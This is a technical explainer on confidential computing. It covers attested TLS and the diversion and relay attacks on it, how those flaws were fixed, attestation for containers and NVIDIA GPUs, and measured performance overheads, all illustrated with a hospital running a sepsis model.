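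Keeping the approved list up to date also takes a lot of work, because every firmware or kernel update changes a measurement. Unmitigated Risk's *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn’t* argues that the infrastructure for maintaining correct values for TPM-based attestation across a mixed fleet of machines largely doesn't exist. It cites an IDC survey in which 84% of IT leaders named validating attestation as their top challenge in adopting confidential computing. Some components may be impossible to check, and ANSSI calls on providers to support remote attestation of the entire trusted computing base.

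### Connecting the proof to a network connection

Releasing a single key is enough for stored records, but the hospital may also want to send new readings to the model all day. It would normally send them over Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects most web traffic.

A TLS connection begins with a handshake in which the client and server exchange public values, gˣ and gʸ. Both can then calculate a shared secret, gˣʸ, but an eavesdropper can't. The server then sends a certificate for its name and signs the messages exchanged so far with the matching private key. Both sides use the shared secret and those messages to derive the keys that encrypt the application's data.

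An ordinary certificate doesn't show that the connection ends inside the CVM. Cloud services often pass traffic through gateways and load balancers, and one of these might hold the certificate's private key and decrypt the traffic before forwarding it. Attested TLS is meant to show that the connection does end inside the CVM by combining the handshake with an attestation report.

The designs differ in when the chip signs the report:

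- **Before the handshake:** In Intel's RA-TLS, the TEE generates a key pair, puts a hash of the public key in the report data and places the report inside a certificate. It can reuse this certificate for many connections.
- **During the handshake ("intra-handshake"):** The client sends a nonce in its opening message, and the server obtains a new report before the handshake ends.
- **After the handshake:** The two sides finish an ordinary TLS handshake, then exchange a report over the encrypted connection before sending any sensitive data.

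### Diversion attacks

In 2026, researchers showed that several designs for attested TLS can leave a client connected to the wrong machine. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026), the earlier of two main studies, analysed the protocols with ProVerif, a program that looks for sequences of messages that would let an attacker break a security goal. ProVerif treats the underlying cryptography as perfect, so any attack it finds comes from a flaw in the protocol's logic.

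*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* reports diversion attacks on Intel's RA-TLS and on a draft IETF standard for attestation during the handshake. Both protocols replaced the server's usual certificate with attestation evidence. The client therefore checked what software the server was running but not which server it was. An attacker who controlled the network could redirect the connection to any other TEE running the same software.

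The hospital's readings could then go to a genuine CVM running the approved model on a machine that an attacker has physically compromised. Sardar and colleagues write that one compromised TEE anywhere in the world could be used to break the security of every such connection. The key-release example above has the same weakness, because its checks would accept any genuine machine running the approved software.

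The remedy is for the client to check the server's identity as well. It can require a certificate from a recognised authority in addition to the report. Because reports can include a chip identifier, the client could also accept only particular chips, but it would then need a trustworthy list of the provider's chips. Participants in the IETF discussion have asked where a client would get such a list.

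### Relay attacks and the seven bindings

The later study looked at relay attacks, which remain possible even after the identity problem is fixed. In a relay attack, the client accepts a genuine report from one machine while its encrypted connection ends at another. The second machine doesn't need to be a TEE. It can read the hospital's data, pass it to the real CVM and return the real answer, so nothing appears to be wrong.

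Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet tested seven choices of report data for attestation during the handshake. The table follows the list in Sardar's *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (2026), with updated examples from Sardar and colleagues.

| Method | What goes into the report data | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The client's TLS nonce, a random number in any TLS opening message | An earlier Meta design |
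| 2 | A separate nonce for attestation | None named |
| 3 | The early exporter, a value calculated from the opening message | None named |
| 4 | The server's public key | None named |
| 5 | Attestation nonce and early exporter | None named in the later list |
| 6 | Attestation nonce and public key | Cocos AI 0.8.2; Edgeless Systems' Contrast; Meta's updated design |
| 7 | Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | An IETF draft, in the later list |

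None of the seven methods fully prevented relay attacks in the ProVerif analysis. Method 1 fails most simply because an attacker can pass the client's nonce to a genuine CVM and return the resulting report as its own. Method 4 resists this attack as long as the private key stays inside the TEE, because the attacker also needs that key to sign the handshake. An attacker with a copy of the key can use the CVM's report to support its own connection.

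The researchers wanted each report to belong to exactly one connection. Formally, if a client accepts evidence e on a connection with secret x, and the server produced e on a connection with secret y, then x = y. They tested this at three levels, using the shared secret gˣʸ at level 1, the key that protects the client's handshake messages at level 2, and the key that encrypts the client's application data at level 3. Achieving level 3 guarantees levels 1 and 2.

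Only level 3 protects the hospital's readings, but Sardar concludes that attestation during the handshake can reach level 2 at most. The application key depends on all the server's handshake messages, including the one that carries the report. To include the key in the report, the chip would have to sign a value that depends on the resulting signature.

### How much depends on a leaked key?

The flaw's official record is CVE-2026-33697, published on 26 March 2026. It covers only Cocos AI, versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, on both AMD and Intel hardware. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes an attacker who may be able to extract the temporary private key the server uses in the handshake. CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697* adds that the evidence is bound to this key but not to the TLS channel, so an attacker with the key can relay the session. The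 severity score is 7.5 out of 10, which, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), is based on a highly complex attack that requires local access.

Some press accounts made the finding sound broader than the CVE record, which is about Cocos AI. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, summarising an article in The Register, mentions the CVE alongside Contrast and Meta's service for WhatsApp. Sardar and colleagues consider those two vulnerable as well, and in July Edgeless Systems published its own advisory about relay attacks on Contrast. But in all these cases, the chips' signatures and memory protection worked as designed.

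A defender of methods 4, 6 and 7 could argue that they fail only if a private key leaks from the TEE, which the hardware is supposed to prevent. An attacker who can read keys from a CVM's memory might well be able to read the patient records too, and no protocol would help. This is true of the most powerful attackers. Because the attack requires a leaked key, the CVE does not mean that anyone on the network can intercept a Cocos AI session.

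The argument is less convincing if an attacker can get the key without general access to the CVM. An administrator might load the key into the CVM from outside, a software bug might reveal only a small part of memory, or two copies of a virtual machine might generate the same "random" key. If the attestation is bound only to the key, the attacker could use the leaked key to intercept later connections as well. Binding the attestation to each connection would limit the damage.

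Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, make this comparison more exact. They describe two sets of resources that are each enough for an attacker to read a client's requests while relaying them to the real service:

T ∧ R ⇒ success

T ∧ R₀ ∧ B ⇒ success

T is whatever satisfies the client's identity check, such as the certificate's private key. R is access to a live TEE that the client would accept, in circumstances that let the attacker recover the request. R₀ is an ordinary computer, and B is a copy of the attested secret. The symbol ∧ means "and".

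If a service uses one long-lived key for both its certificate and attestation, an attacker who steals that key gets both T and B, and can then complete the attack with an ordinary computer. If the report instead attests to a new secret for every connection, a stolen certificate key provides only T. This seems a good reason to bind reports to connections, even for tenants who trust their hardware.

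Sardar and colleagues call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. They compare its severity score of 7.5 with lower scores for several hardware attacks, such as 5.3 for BadRAM. The comparison is weak evidence because severity scores don't measure how often attackers succeed, and two of the physical attacks in their list have no score because no one issued a CVE for them.

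### The vendors' responses and the repairs

The researchers first reported the flaw to a vendor on 7 October 2025. The developers of Cocos AI publicly acknowledged the design's limits in February 2026, and Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina credit the researchers and discuss changes in *TLS and TEEs*. No patch was available when the CVE appeared. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* lists measures that reduce the risk without removing it, including up-to-date firmware, strict checks on every field of the report and certificates from a recognised authority on both sides.

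Other projects moved away from the design over the summer. The Confidential Computing Consortium's test implementation closed in July, and the IETF draft was withdrawn a day later. In September the company Privasys archived two of its libraries and switched to attestation after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues wrote that month that, by their analysis, Contrast and Meta's system remained vulnerable.

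Attestation after the handshake avoids the circular problem because the application keys already exist. TLS lets both sides derive an extra value, called an exporter, from the secrets of an established connection. The CVM can put a hash of this value and a nonce in its report data. An attacker with separate connections to the client and the CVM would have a different exporter value for each, so the CVM's report wouldn't match the client's connection. Sardar reported in a message to the IETF's TLS group, *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, that evidence without such a binding remained open to relay attacks.

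This design also lets the client ask for new reports during a long connection. But the application must hold back its data until the check finishes, so developers have to change the software above TLS. Sardar's slides list no known attacks on the design as of April 2026, which is encouraging but doesn't prove it secure.

The IETF has set up the SEAT (Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport) working group to write a standard, and its charter requires formal analysis. The members still disagree about the design. One current draft keeps attestation in the handshake and adds more afterwards. Sardar and colleagues object that the handshake attestation still contains no shared secret, and that it adds complexity without a clear benefit if the client needs the later check anyway.

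Gu and colleagues built TLSLatch to repair existing applications without changing the application, its TLS library or its certificates. It attests that the server's value gʸ for the current connection came from inside the CVM, and it holds back the client's outgoing traffic until this check succeeds. An attacker with a stolen certificate key would also need the secret number y behind this connection's gʸ.

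The developers tested TLSLatch on a server with CVMs from the Chinese chip maker Hygon. Requests of 1 kilobyte took 57% to 66% less time than with a gateway that runs one TLS connection inside another. Requests of 64 megabytes took 44% to 82% less time than with an Alibaba design that encrypts the data a second time. Both alternatives are heavier forms of protection, so these results don't show how TLSLatch's speed compares with that of plain TLS. TLSLatch doesn't protect against an attacker who has both the service's credentials and a compromised TEE that the client accepts.

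Other vendors propose protecting the key or changing the order of events. *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link* (Kolga and Albers, 2026), written for Google Cloud and Fr0ntierX, recommends keeping the key in an SVSM, a small program at SEV-SNP's highest privilege level, where the CVM's operating system cannot reach it.

Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, recommends attesting each TEE first, giving a shared secret only to those that pass, and building the connection from that secret. Van Lare, an executive at Anjuna, which sells this approach, says it makes diversion impossible because an impostor could not attest. This claim is too strong, because the impostor in a diversion attack is a genuine TEE running the same software, so it can pass attestation and receive the secret too. The approach needs a separate check on which machine is requesting the secret.

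### Attesting one container in a cluster

Many AI services run on Kubernetes, which distributes containers across a cluster of servers. Its basic unit is the pod, a group of one or more containers that run together. Pods start and stop frequently, which makes them awkward to attest with registers designed to record a machine's startup.

Confidential Containers, an open-source project, gives each pod its own CVM. According to Yang and colleagues, whose employers OPPO and Phala develop an alternative, its attestation covers the CVM's operating system but not the contents of the containers. A client could confirm that the CVM was running a trusted version of Linux, but not whether it was running the sepsis model. They also estimate that each pod needs about 2 gigabytes of extra memory, so a server with 64 gigabytes would have room for about 30 pods.

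dstack-capsule puts many pods in one CVM. If it recorded each pod in a TDX register, the register's value would change with every new pod, and a verifier would need the complete history to interpret it. The system therefore uses the registers only for the operating system and the agent, a program that manages the pods. Once the node is set up, the system stops adding to the last register and permanently refuses new pods that ask for special privileges.

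The agent puts the pod's identity in the report data. When a pod requests a report, the agent queries the Linux kernel to identify the calling process. It then hashes the pod's identifier together with a hash of the pod's full specification, including its container images, commands and settings, and the chip signs the result. A client checks the chip's signature, the operating system, the startup log and the pod's identity. A key server in a separate TEE can use similar evidence to release storage keys to a particular pod.

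The specification also lists the network addresses the pod may contact. The hospital could help protect its records from the software company by refusing to send them to a pod that is allowed to connect to the company's servers.

The chip can't verify anything about individual pods. It signs 64 bytes that the agent supplies, so the client has to trust the agent to describe the pod correctly and the shared kernel to keep pods apart. An intruder who broke out of another pod and took over the agent could obtain valid reports with false pod identities. For patient records, running each pod in its own CVM is probably worth the extra memory, because the hardware then isolates the pods from each other.

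A separate CVM still needs a reliable way to control which containers it runs. Contrast does this with automatically generated policies, but in August 2026 Edgeless Systems disclosed that these did not detect every substitution of a container image, a flaw it rated critical. The company had fixed a related error in an earlier product, Constellation, in 2023. According to GitLab's *GMS-2023-409* (2023), Constellation's attestation tied a new server's key to its TPM but not to the software state the TPM had recorded. A sufficiently privileged insider at the cloud provider could have added a server they controlled to a customer's cluster.

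### Dependence on the chip maker

Better protocols can't remove the need to trust the chip maker, because every verifier ends by checking a certificate from AMD, Intel or another manufacturer.

For European customers this is also a political question, because the main manufacturers are outside Europe. In a July talk to the IETF, Sardar (2026) argued that dependence on foreign manufacturers, together with possible supply-chain attacks, means Europe cannot claim digital sovereignty, or control over its own data and systems. He added that the United States also has a problem, because an attacker could relay a connection to anywhere in the world.

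Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) is also cautious. Its deputy press spokesperson, Carina Hilt, told The Register that confidential computing "alone cannot satisfy the requirements for digital sovereignty" and doesn't remove the dependence on other services, such as identity and key management. Sardar and colleagues present her statement as support for their findings on attested TLS, but she doesn't mention those attacks in the part they quote.

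The BSI's point about key management applies to the hospital. If the cloud provider runs the key server, it can release K to any machine it likes, and the hospital's checks on the CVM won't matter. The hospital can avoid this by running the key server and verifier itself or choosing an operator independent of the cloud provider. The hospital would still have to rely on the chip maker.

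## How is the protection extended to GPUs, and what does it cost?

A GPU needs its own protection because it computes on unencrypted data in memory that the CVM's processor doesn't control. NVIDIA's design creates a protected region inside the GPU and encrypts data traveling between that region and the CVM. For language models, the measured loss of speed ranges from almost nothing to nearly 40%, depending mostly on the software and on how the operator divides the work among GPUs.

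Disks and network cards only store or carry data, so the CVM can encrypt the hospital's records before handing them over, and the device never needs the key. But a GPU has to multiply the sepsis model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training) by numbers derived from a patient's readings, so it needs both in plaintext. Both reach the GPU over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its devices, which a hostile host or someone with physical access can monitor. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that reconstructed neural networks by snooping on the memory and PCIe wiring of unprotected machines.

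### From the CVM to the GPU's memory

Suppose the model's weights are in a CVM's private memory and have to reach an H100. This GPU belongs to NVIDIA's Hopper generation. The transfer goes roughly as follows:

1. The operator switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it. The GPU runs only firmware signed by NVIDIA. It sets aside most of its memory as a "compute protected region" and blocks the host from that region and from most of its control registers.
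2. NVIDIA's driver, running inside the CVM, performs a handshake with a small controller on the GPU. They follow the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating devices, and agree on a shared secret much as the two sides of a TLS connection do.
3. Both sides derive session keys from the secret. An H100 uses 44 of them, with separate keys for different directions, parts of the GPU and types of software.
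4. The CVM encrypts the weights and writes them to a bounce buffer, which is ordinary shared memory that both the host and the GPU can read.
5. A copy engine, a part of the GPU that moves data, fetches the encrypted weights, checks that nobody has changed them and decrypts them into the protected region.
6. The GPU calculates on the plaintext at full speed. Results return to the CVM by the same route, encrypted under a different key.

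Data on the link gets stronger protection than data in the server's main memory. The GPU and the CVM use AES-GCM, which for each message computes:

(C, A) = Enc(K, v, P)

- P is the plaintext, C is the ciphertext and K is the session key.
- v is a 96-bit number that changes with every message.
- A is an authentication tag, which the receiver recomputes to detect changes.

The sender and receiver each keep a copy of a counter, v, and increase it after every message, so the same plaintext gives a different ciphertext each time. If the host resends an old message, the receiver checks it with the new v, the tag doesn't match and decryption fails. AES-XTS, which encrypts main memory, has no such counter.

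A key must never be used twice with the same v, so long-running systems need to replace their keys. Release notes from NVIDIA (2025) list key replacement as unsupported on Blackwell (the generation after Hopper) and in Hopper's eight-GPU mode. In that mode, an application that used up all its values of v would crash, and the tenant would have to restart the CVM to get new keys.

Outsiders have had to infer some of these steps because the software that moves an ordinary program's data is closed-source. Gu and colleagues could see it requesting the session keys but not everything it did with them. Asad and Grunseid (2026) provide some direct evidence for the newer generation in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They traced the CVM's encryption library while copying 8.25 gibibytes back from a GPU and counted 17,505 decryption calls. The calls covered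 8.44 gibibytes, which suggests that all the copied data crossed the link encrypted.

### Attesting the GPU

The hospital also needs to know that the GPU is genuine and running approved firmware. NVIDIA burns a unique private key, the device identity key, into each GPU during manufacture and issues a certificate for it. When the GPU starts, it derives an attestation key from a built-in secret and measurements of its firmware, and uses this key to sign its reports. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key.

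A verifier inside the CVM follows a chain of five certificates, from the attestation key through the individual GPU, NVIDIA's provisioning authority and the GPU model to NVIDIA's root certificate. The driver supplies the last three. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy, so a tampered driver can't substitute a false one. It also checks with an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

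The report contains 64 measurement records of firmware and settings. The verifier compares them with reference integrity manifests, which are signed lists of acceptable values that NVIDIA publishes for each version of the driver and of the GPU's startup firmware. If everything matches, the user can mark the GPU as ready, and the driver will then accept work. Because NVIDIA publishes the manifests, the hospital doesn't have to compile its own list of approved GPU measurements, but NVIDIA decides which versions of its own firmware are acceptable.

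Attestation has to cover both the GPU and the CPU. The GPU's report doesn't show whether the driver at the other end of the encrypted link is running in a CVM. That driver holds the session keys and handles the plaintext, so the host could read both if the driver were running in an ordinary virtual machine. The CPU's report measures the CVM's software but not the GPU, so the host could attach a GPU with confidential mode switched off.

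The hospital therefore needs both reports and evidence that the two chips are working together. The CVM's software can check the GPU before using it, and the CPU's report then shows that the CVM started with software that makes this check. NVIDIA also runs a remote attestation service that checks the GPU's report together with the measurements from AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX. This normally happens once, at startup, before the CVM receives any decryption keys. Either approach fails if an attacker can forge the CPU's report, as researchers have done to make GPU work running outside a TEE appear protected.

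### The IBM and Ohio State study

In a study presented at the MLSys conference in 2026, Gu and colleagues from IBM Research and Ohio State University examined how well the H100's protection works in practice. Their server had two AMD EPYC processors with SEV-SNP and eight H100s, and they gave each CVM they tested one GPU. They modified NVIDIA's open-source drivers to record what passed between the CVM and the GPU, then inspected the shared memory from the host.

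The researchers first tested the firewall around the GPU's control registers, the storage locations that software uses to configure and monitor a chip. Acting as a hostile host, they read all 16 megabytes of the register space in about 4.2 million 4-byte reads, first with confidential mode off and then with it on. With the mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a nonzero value. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, 0.19% returned an error, and 1,042 locations, or 0.02%, still returned nonzero values.

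The host presumably needs to read some of these registers to manage the hardware. NVIDIA hasn't published what most of them do, so the result doesn't show that they leak anything about a tenant. The researchers ask NVIDIA to explain what the exposed registers do and why the host needs them.

They then identified six paths by which data moves between the CVM and the GPU:

| Path | What it carries | What the researchers found |
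|---|---|---|
| Remote procedure calls (RPC) | The driver's commands to the GPU's controller, and the replies | Contents encrypted; headers and queue positions left in plaintext |
| Controller memory transfers | Data that the driver reads from or writes to GPU memory | Contents encrypted; timing depends on size |
| Memory faults | Reports of invalid memory accesses | Contents encrypted; the host can see when a new report arrives |
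| Unified virtual memory | Memory pages that move automatically between the CPU and GPU | Most of the path protected; one setup channel's queue and progress signals exposed |
| Memory scrubbing | Commands to wipe memory after use | Commands signed but readable; completion signals unprotected |
| CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform | The tenant's data, model and GPU programs | Undetermined, because the software is closed-source |

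The most significant exposure is in the RPC path. The host can't read a command's contents, but it can find the queue in memory, follow its activity and sometimes infer the type of command from the header. It can also change the queue positions, which mark the next command to read or write. This could make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands, which the researchers describe as a possible partial loss of integrity. They recommend encrypting the headers and queue positions along with the contents.

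The timing test covered all 4,394 controller transfers during one CVM's lifetime. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, while those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. A host watching the RPC channel might therefore be able to tell large transfers from small ones. The researchers suggest making every call take the same time or adding random delays.

The scrubbing result follows from a hardware limit. The GPU's security processor can decrypt data but can't encrypt it, so it sends its "finished" signals to the driver unprotected, and a hostile host could alter them. The scrubbing commands are signed, so the host can't change them without detection.

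None of this gave the researchers a tenant's weights, data or keys. The study is better evidence of gaps in the peripheral protections than of a break in the encryption. The researchers left CUDA, the path that matters most to the hospital, largely unexamined. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security team. Their tests used H100s with driver versions 550 and 570, so the results may not hold for Blackwell or newer drivers.

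### Hopper and Blackwell

Large language models often need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. Hopper's original confidential mode allowed only one GPU per CVM, so it did not have to protect this traffic. NVIDIA later added a mode called Protected PCIe, which gives a single CVM all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them. This mode still encrypts data between the CPU and the GPUs, but not between GPUs. NVIDIA says it left out NVLink encryption to improve performance. Attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs, but someone who physically tapped the NVLink wiring might be able to read the traffic.

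According to the company white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), Blackwell encrypts NVLink in hardware and supports up to eight GPUs in one CVM. Software support came later, and NVIDIA's release notes from the same month, August 2025, still limited each CVM to one B200, the main Blackwell data-centre GPU. A user later confirmed in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* that eight-GPU systems worked with the 590 driver. Asad and Grunseid also used an eight-GPU system for their 2026 tests.

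Sources conflict on whether Blackwell encrypts the GPU's own high-bandwidth memory, which sits in the same package as the processor. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues write in *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) that the H100 leaves this memory unencrypted and that the B100, another Blackwell GPU, encrypts it, but they didn't test a B100. Asad and Grunseid also describe data in GPU memory as encrypted, but say they did not audit any security property.

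NVIDIA's documents don't support the claim that the B200 encrypts its high-bandwidth memory. The white paper describes encryption on the PCIe and NVLink connections but doesn't mention it for this memory. The August 2025 release notes mention memory encryption only for the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell GPU that uses external memory, and not for the B200, which they describe on the page before. A tenant should probably assume that the B200's memory is unencrypted until NVIDIA says otherwise.

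Whether the GPU's memory is encrypted matters only for some attackers, because the GPU's firewall is supposed to keep the host's software out either way. To read on-package memory directly, an attacker would have to open the package and probe tiny connections, with a high risk of destroying the chip. NVIDIA doesn't claim to protect against such sophisticated physical attacks.

| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) |
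|---|---|---|
| GPUs per CVM | One, or all eight in a server | Up to eight |
| CPU–GPU link | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | Encrypted, through bounce buffers; direct access planned |
| Links between GPUs | Not encrypted | Encrypted in hardware |
| On-package memory | Not encrypted, according to Chrapek and colleagues | Disputed; NVIDIA's documents don't claim encryption |

The planned direct access would let the GPU read the CVM's private memory without a bounce buffer. It requires both the CPU and the GPU to support two standards, TDISP for admitting a device to a TEE and IDE for encrypting PCIe traffic in hardware. The white paper lists this as an option for Blackwell, but Asad and Grunseid report that the necessary support was not yet shipping for their system in June 2026. NVIDIA's next step is larger systems such as Vera Rubin NVL72, which is meant to put 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in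 a single protected domain, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*.

### Measurements of the slowdown

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Throughput is the number of tokens the system produces per second for all its users. Latency is how long one user waits, either for the first token or between later ones. The batch size is the number of requests the GPU processes together.

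Three sets of measurements cover the two GPU generations:

| Measured by | Hardware | Model and load | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 NVL | Llama 2 7B, various batch and input sizes | 4.4–7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B, 16–64 simultaneous requests | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, modified software | Qwen2.5-72B, 1–32 simultaneous requests | Under 1% |
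| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, modified software | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 simultaneous requests | 2.8–3.6% |
| NVIDIA | HGX B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, 4–256 simultaneous requests | 1.0–7.5% |

Chrapek and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, rented a confidential machine and a similar ordinary one from Microsoft's Azure cloud. The confidential machine's performance loss shrank as they increased the batch size and the length of the input. They couldn't control the underlying hardware, so small differences between the two machines may have affected the result.

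Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, made a more controlled comparison. They used one server with Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200s, and ran each test with the protection on and off. With the standard version of SGLang, a popular program for serving language models, 64 simultaneous requests to Qwen3-8B produced 11,137 tokens per second without protection and 6,805 with it. The average time between tokens rose from 5.48 to 8.28 milliseconds, and the wait for the first token rose from 259 to 409 milliseconds.

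The cause was mainly a delay in copying each new token back to the CPU. Normally SGLang makes this copy while the GPU starts on the next token. In confidential mode the copy goes through the bounce buffer and SGLang must wait for it, leaving the GPU idle. Moving the copy to a separate worker process removed most of the delay. On one GPU, the time between tokens fell from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without protection.

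The figure of under 1% comes from a model nine times as large as Qwen3-8B. A larger model spends longer on each token, so a fixed delay makes up a smaller share of the total. The table therefore somewhat overstates the effect of the software changes, although the improvement in token times shows that they caused most of the reduction in overhead.

The main test ran MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters (weights), on eight GPUs, using inputs of 1,024 tokens and outputs of 2,048. Each of two rounds had five runs with protection and five without. The median performance loss from protection was 3.6% in the first round and 2.8% in the second. With four GPUs, the loss was 1.5%, and the system produced 94% as many tokens as with eight.

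NVIDIA claims that performance with protection is "nearly identical (up to 98%)" to performance without it. The company measured this itself on a B300 server with Intel TDX, using Qwen3.5-397B and a similarly modified version of SGLang. With inputs and outputs of 1,024 tokens, throughput was 98.0% of the unprotected rate at 4 simultaneous requests but 92.5% at 128. With inputs of 8,192 tokens, it stayed between 96.4% and 99.0%. The published table doesn't include the wait for the first token.

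NVIDIA's figures are plausible, since they fall in the same range as Asad and Grunseid's results for well-configured systems. But both teams chose software adapted to confidential mode, so a tenant who installs a standard version could see a much larger loss.

### One slowdown worked out

Small batches can suffer badly because much of the cost is fixed. To produce one token for each request, the CPU sends the GPU a series of commands to launch small programs. Confidential mode adds a delay to each launch, whether the program handles one request or a hundred. The relative increase in time is:

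s = n × c / t

- n is the number of launches per step, where one step produces one token for every request in the batch.
- c is the extra time per launch.
- t is the time a step takes without protection.

Asad and Grunseid measured a launch at 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, so c is about 12.25 microseconds. They also ran Qwen3.5-9B on one B200 using vLLM, another serving program, with a batch size of 8. The model produced 1,772 tokens per second without protection and 1,179 with it.

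Each step produces 8 tokens, so a step took 8 / 1,772 seconds, or 4.51 milliseconds, without protection and 8 / 1,179 seconds, or 6.79 milliseconds, with it. Dividing the difference of 2.28 milliseconds by 12.25 microseconds gives about 186 launches, close to the 185 that Asad and Grunseid attribute to how vLLM divides up each step.

The slowdown s is 2.28 / 4.51, or about 50%. This is equivalent to a 33% loss of throughput, because 1,179 is about two-thirds of 1,772. If the hospital paid the same hourly rent for both machines, each token would cost 50% more. With a larger batch, a step might take 15 milliseconds, and the same 2.28 milliseconds would add only 15%.

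The remedy is to send fewer launches. NVIDIA's software can record a sequence of launches as a "CUDA graph" and start it with one command. In a synthetic test with 181 launches per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.41 times as long without a graph and 1.04 times as long with one. The extra time without a graph was about 20 microseconds per launch, and Asad and Grunseid measured 31 microseconds on an eight-GPU system. The 12 microseconds used in the calculation is therefore closer to a minimum than to a typical value.

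Frequent small transfers are slow for a similar reason. Setting up encryption takes 3 to 6 microseconds per transfer, regardless of size. On one B200, data moved at 0.13 gigabytes per second in 4-kilobyte pieces and at 9.64 gigabytes per second in 64-megabyte pieces. The encryption for each GPU ran on one processor core at a time, so adding cores didn't help. NVIDIA recommends a recent version of the OpenSSL encryption library, which uses newer processor instructions to speed up encryption.

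Large transfers are slower too, but a model that stays in GPU memory needs only one large transfer, when it loads. Asad and Grunseid give two speeds for the encrypted link, about 10 gigabytes per second in one test and 3.5 in another, compared with 51.6 for an unencrypted one. If the sepsis model had 16 gigabytes of weights, loading them would take 1.6 to 4.6 seconds instead of 0.3. The hospital would hardly notice this delay at startup, but it would be a serious problem if the model didn't fit on the GPU and the CPU had to keep sending parts of it.

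### The cost of several GPUs

With several GPUs, larger batches may lose more performance, the reverse of the usual pattern. In the MiniMax test, the loss was about zero with 1 to 8 simultaneous requests and 5.4% with 64 or 128. In NVIDIA's results for shorter inputs, the loss also generally grows as requests increase to 128. The modified software in these tests had already removed most of the fixed delay, leaving the overhead of encrypting traffic between GPUs, and that traffic grows with the number of requests.

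Asad and Grunseid found that NVLink encryption reduced the speed of direct copies between GPUs by 11% to 18% and raised the delay for a small write from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. For operations that combine results from all the GPUs, they report a reduction in speed of about 10%, but their figures of 185 and 156 gigabytes per second imply nearly 16%. By contrast, according to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread, NVLink encryption on Blackwell will not degrade performance because the hardware works at or near the full speed of the link.

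The effect on users depends on how often the GPUs have to communicate. Reading the input creates a burst of traffic between them, while producing each later token creates much less. With 1,024-token inputs and 32 simultaneous requests, the performance loss fell from 14.4% for 256-token outputs to 1.1% for 2,048-token outputs. A sepsis model that reads a long record and returns a short alert would be at the high end of this range if it needed several GPUs, but it would avoid this loss if it fit on one.

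Operators can also divide a model in ways that need less communication. In tensor parallelism, GPUs share the arithmetic within each layer and must combine their results each time. In expert parallelism, different GPUs hold different specialised parts of the model. Asad and Grunseid tested MiniMax-M2.7 with some tensor parallelism and saw the loss rise from 9.0% to 14.5% as inputs grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. For Qwen3.5-397B with no tensor parallelism, the loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9%. The tests used different models and numbers of GPUs, so the opposite trends are more reliable than any estimate of how much switching would help.

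The protection slows training more than it slows running a finished model, because GPUs exchange data constantly during training. With eight B200s, each training step took 11% to 13% longer for one model in a common 16-bit number format and for another with the best settings. In an 8-bit format, steps took 24% longer. The protection didn't slow the arithmetic in any of these tests. It used only 700 megabytes of each GPU's memory, and power use often fell because the GPUs spent more time waiting.

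Confidential mode also slows data transfer between servers when a model needs more than one. It blocks GPUDirect RDMA, a feature that lets a GPU exchange data directly with a network card, so the data has to pass through the CPUs. Chrapek and colleagues cite earlier measurements of about 3 gigabytes per second between confidential machines, compared with 40 between ordinary ones. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure this case, and they left out the time needed for attestation and starting the CVM.

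### A confidential CPU or a confidential GPU?

A small model may not need a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 on Intel server processors inside SGX and TDX, using AMX, a part of the processor designed for the matrix arithmetic in language models. Intel supported the study and supplied hardware. On one processor, with inputs of 1,024 tokens and outputs of 128, SGX added 5% to 6% overhead and TDX added 6% to 11% compared with running directly on the machine. The TDX overhead includes 2% to 5% from the virtual machine itself.

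The overhead rose sharply when the work was spread over two processors in the same server, to 12% to 24% for TDX and as much as 230% for SGX. The link between the processors encrypts its traffic, and neither technology reliably placed data in the memory nearest to the processor using it. Llama 2 70B was too large for one processor's memory, and with TDX it missed the researchers' target of 200 milliseconds per token, which is roughly the speed at which people read.

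The researchers calculated the cost of a million tokens from Llama 2 7B using Google Cloud's rates for spare capacity. With inputs and outputs of 128 tokens and a batch size of 1, the confidential GPU cost up to twice as much as the CPU with TDX. The CPU's advantage disappeared at a batch size of 128, because a GPU is worth its higher rent only when it processes many requests at once. Longer inputs had an even stronger effect. At a batch size of 4, doubling the input length turned an 86% advantage for the CPU into a 10% disadvantage.

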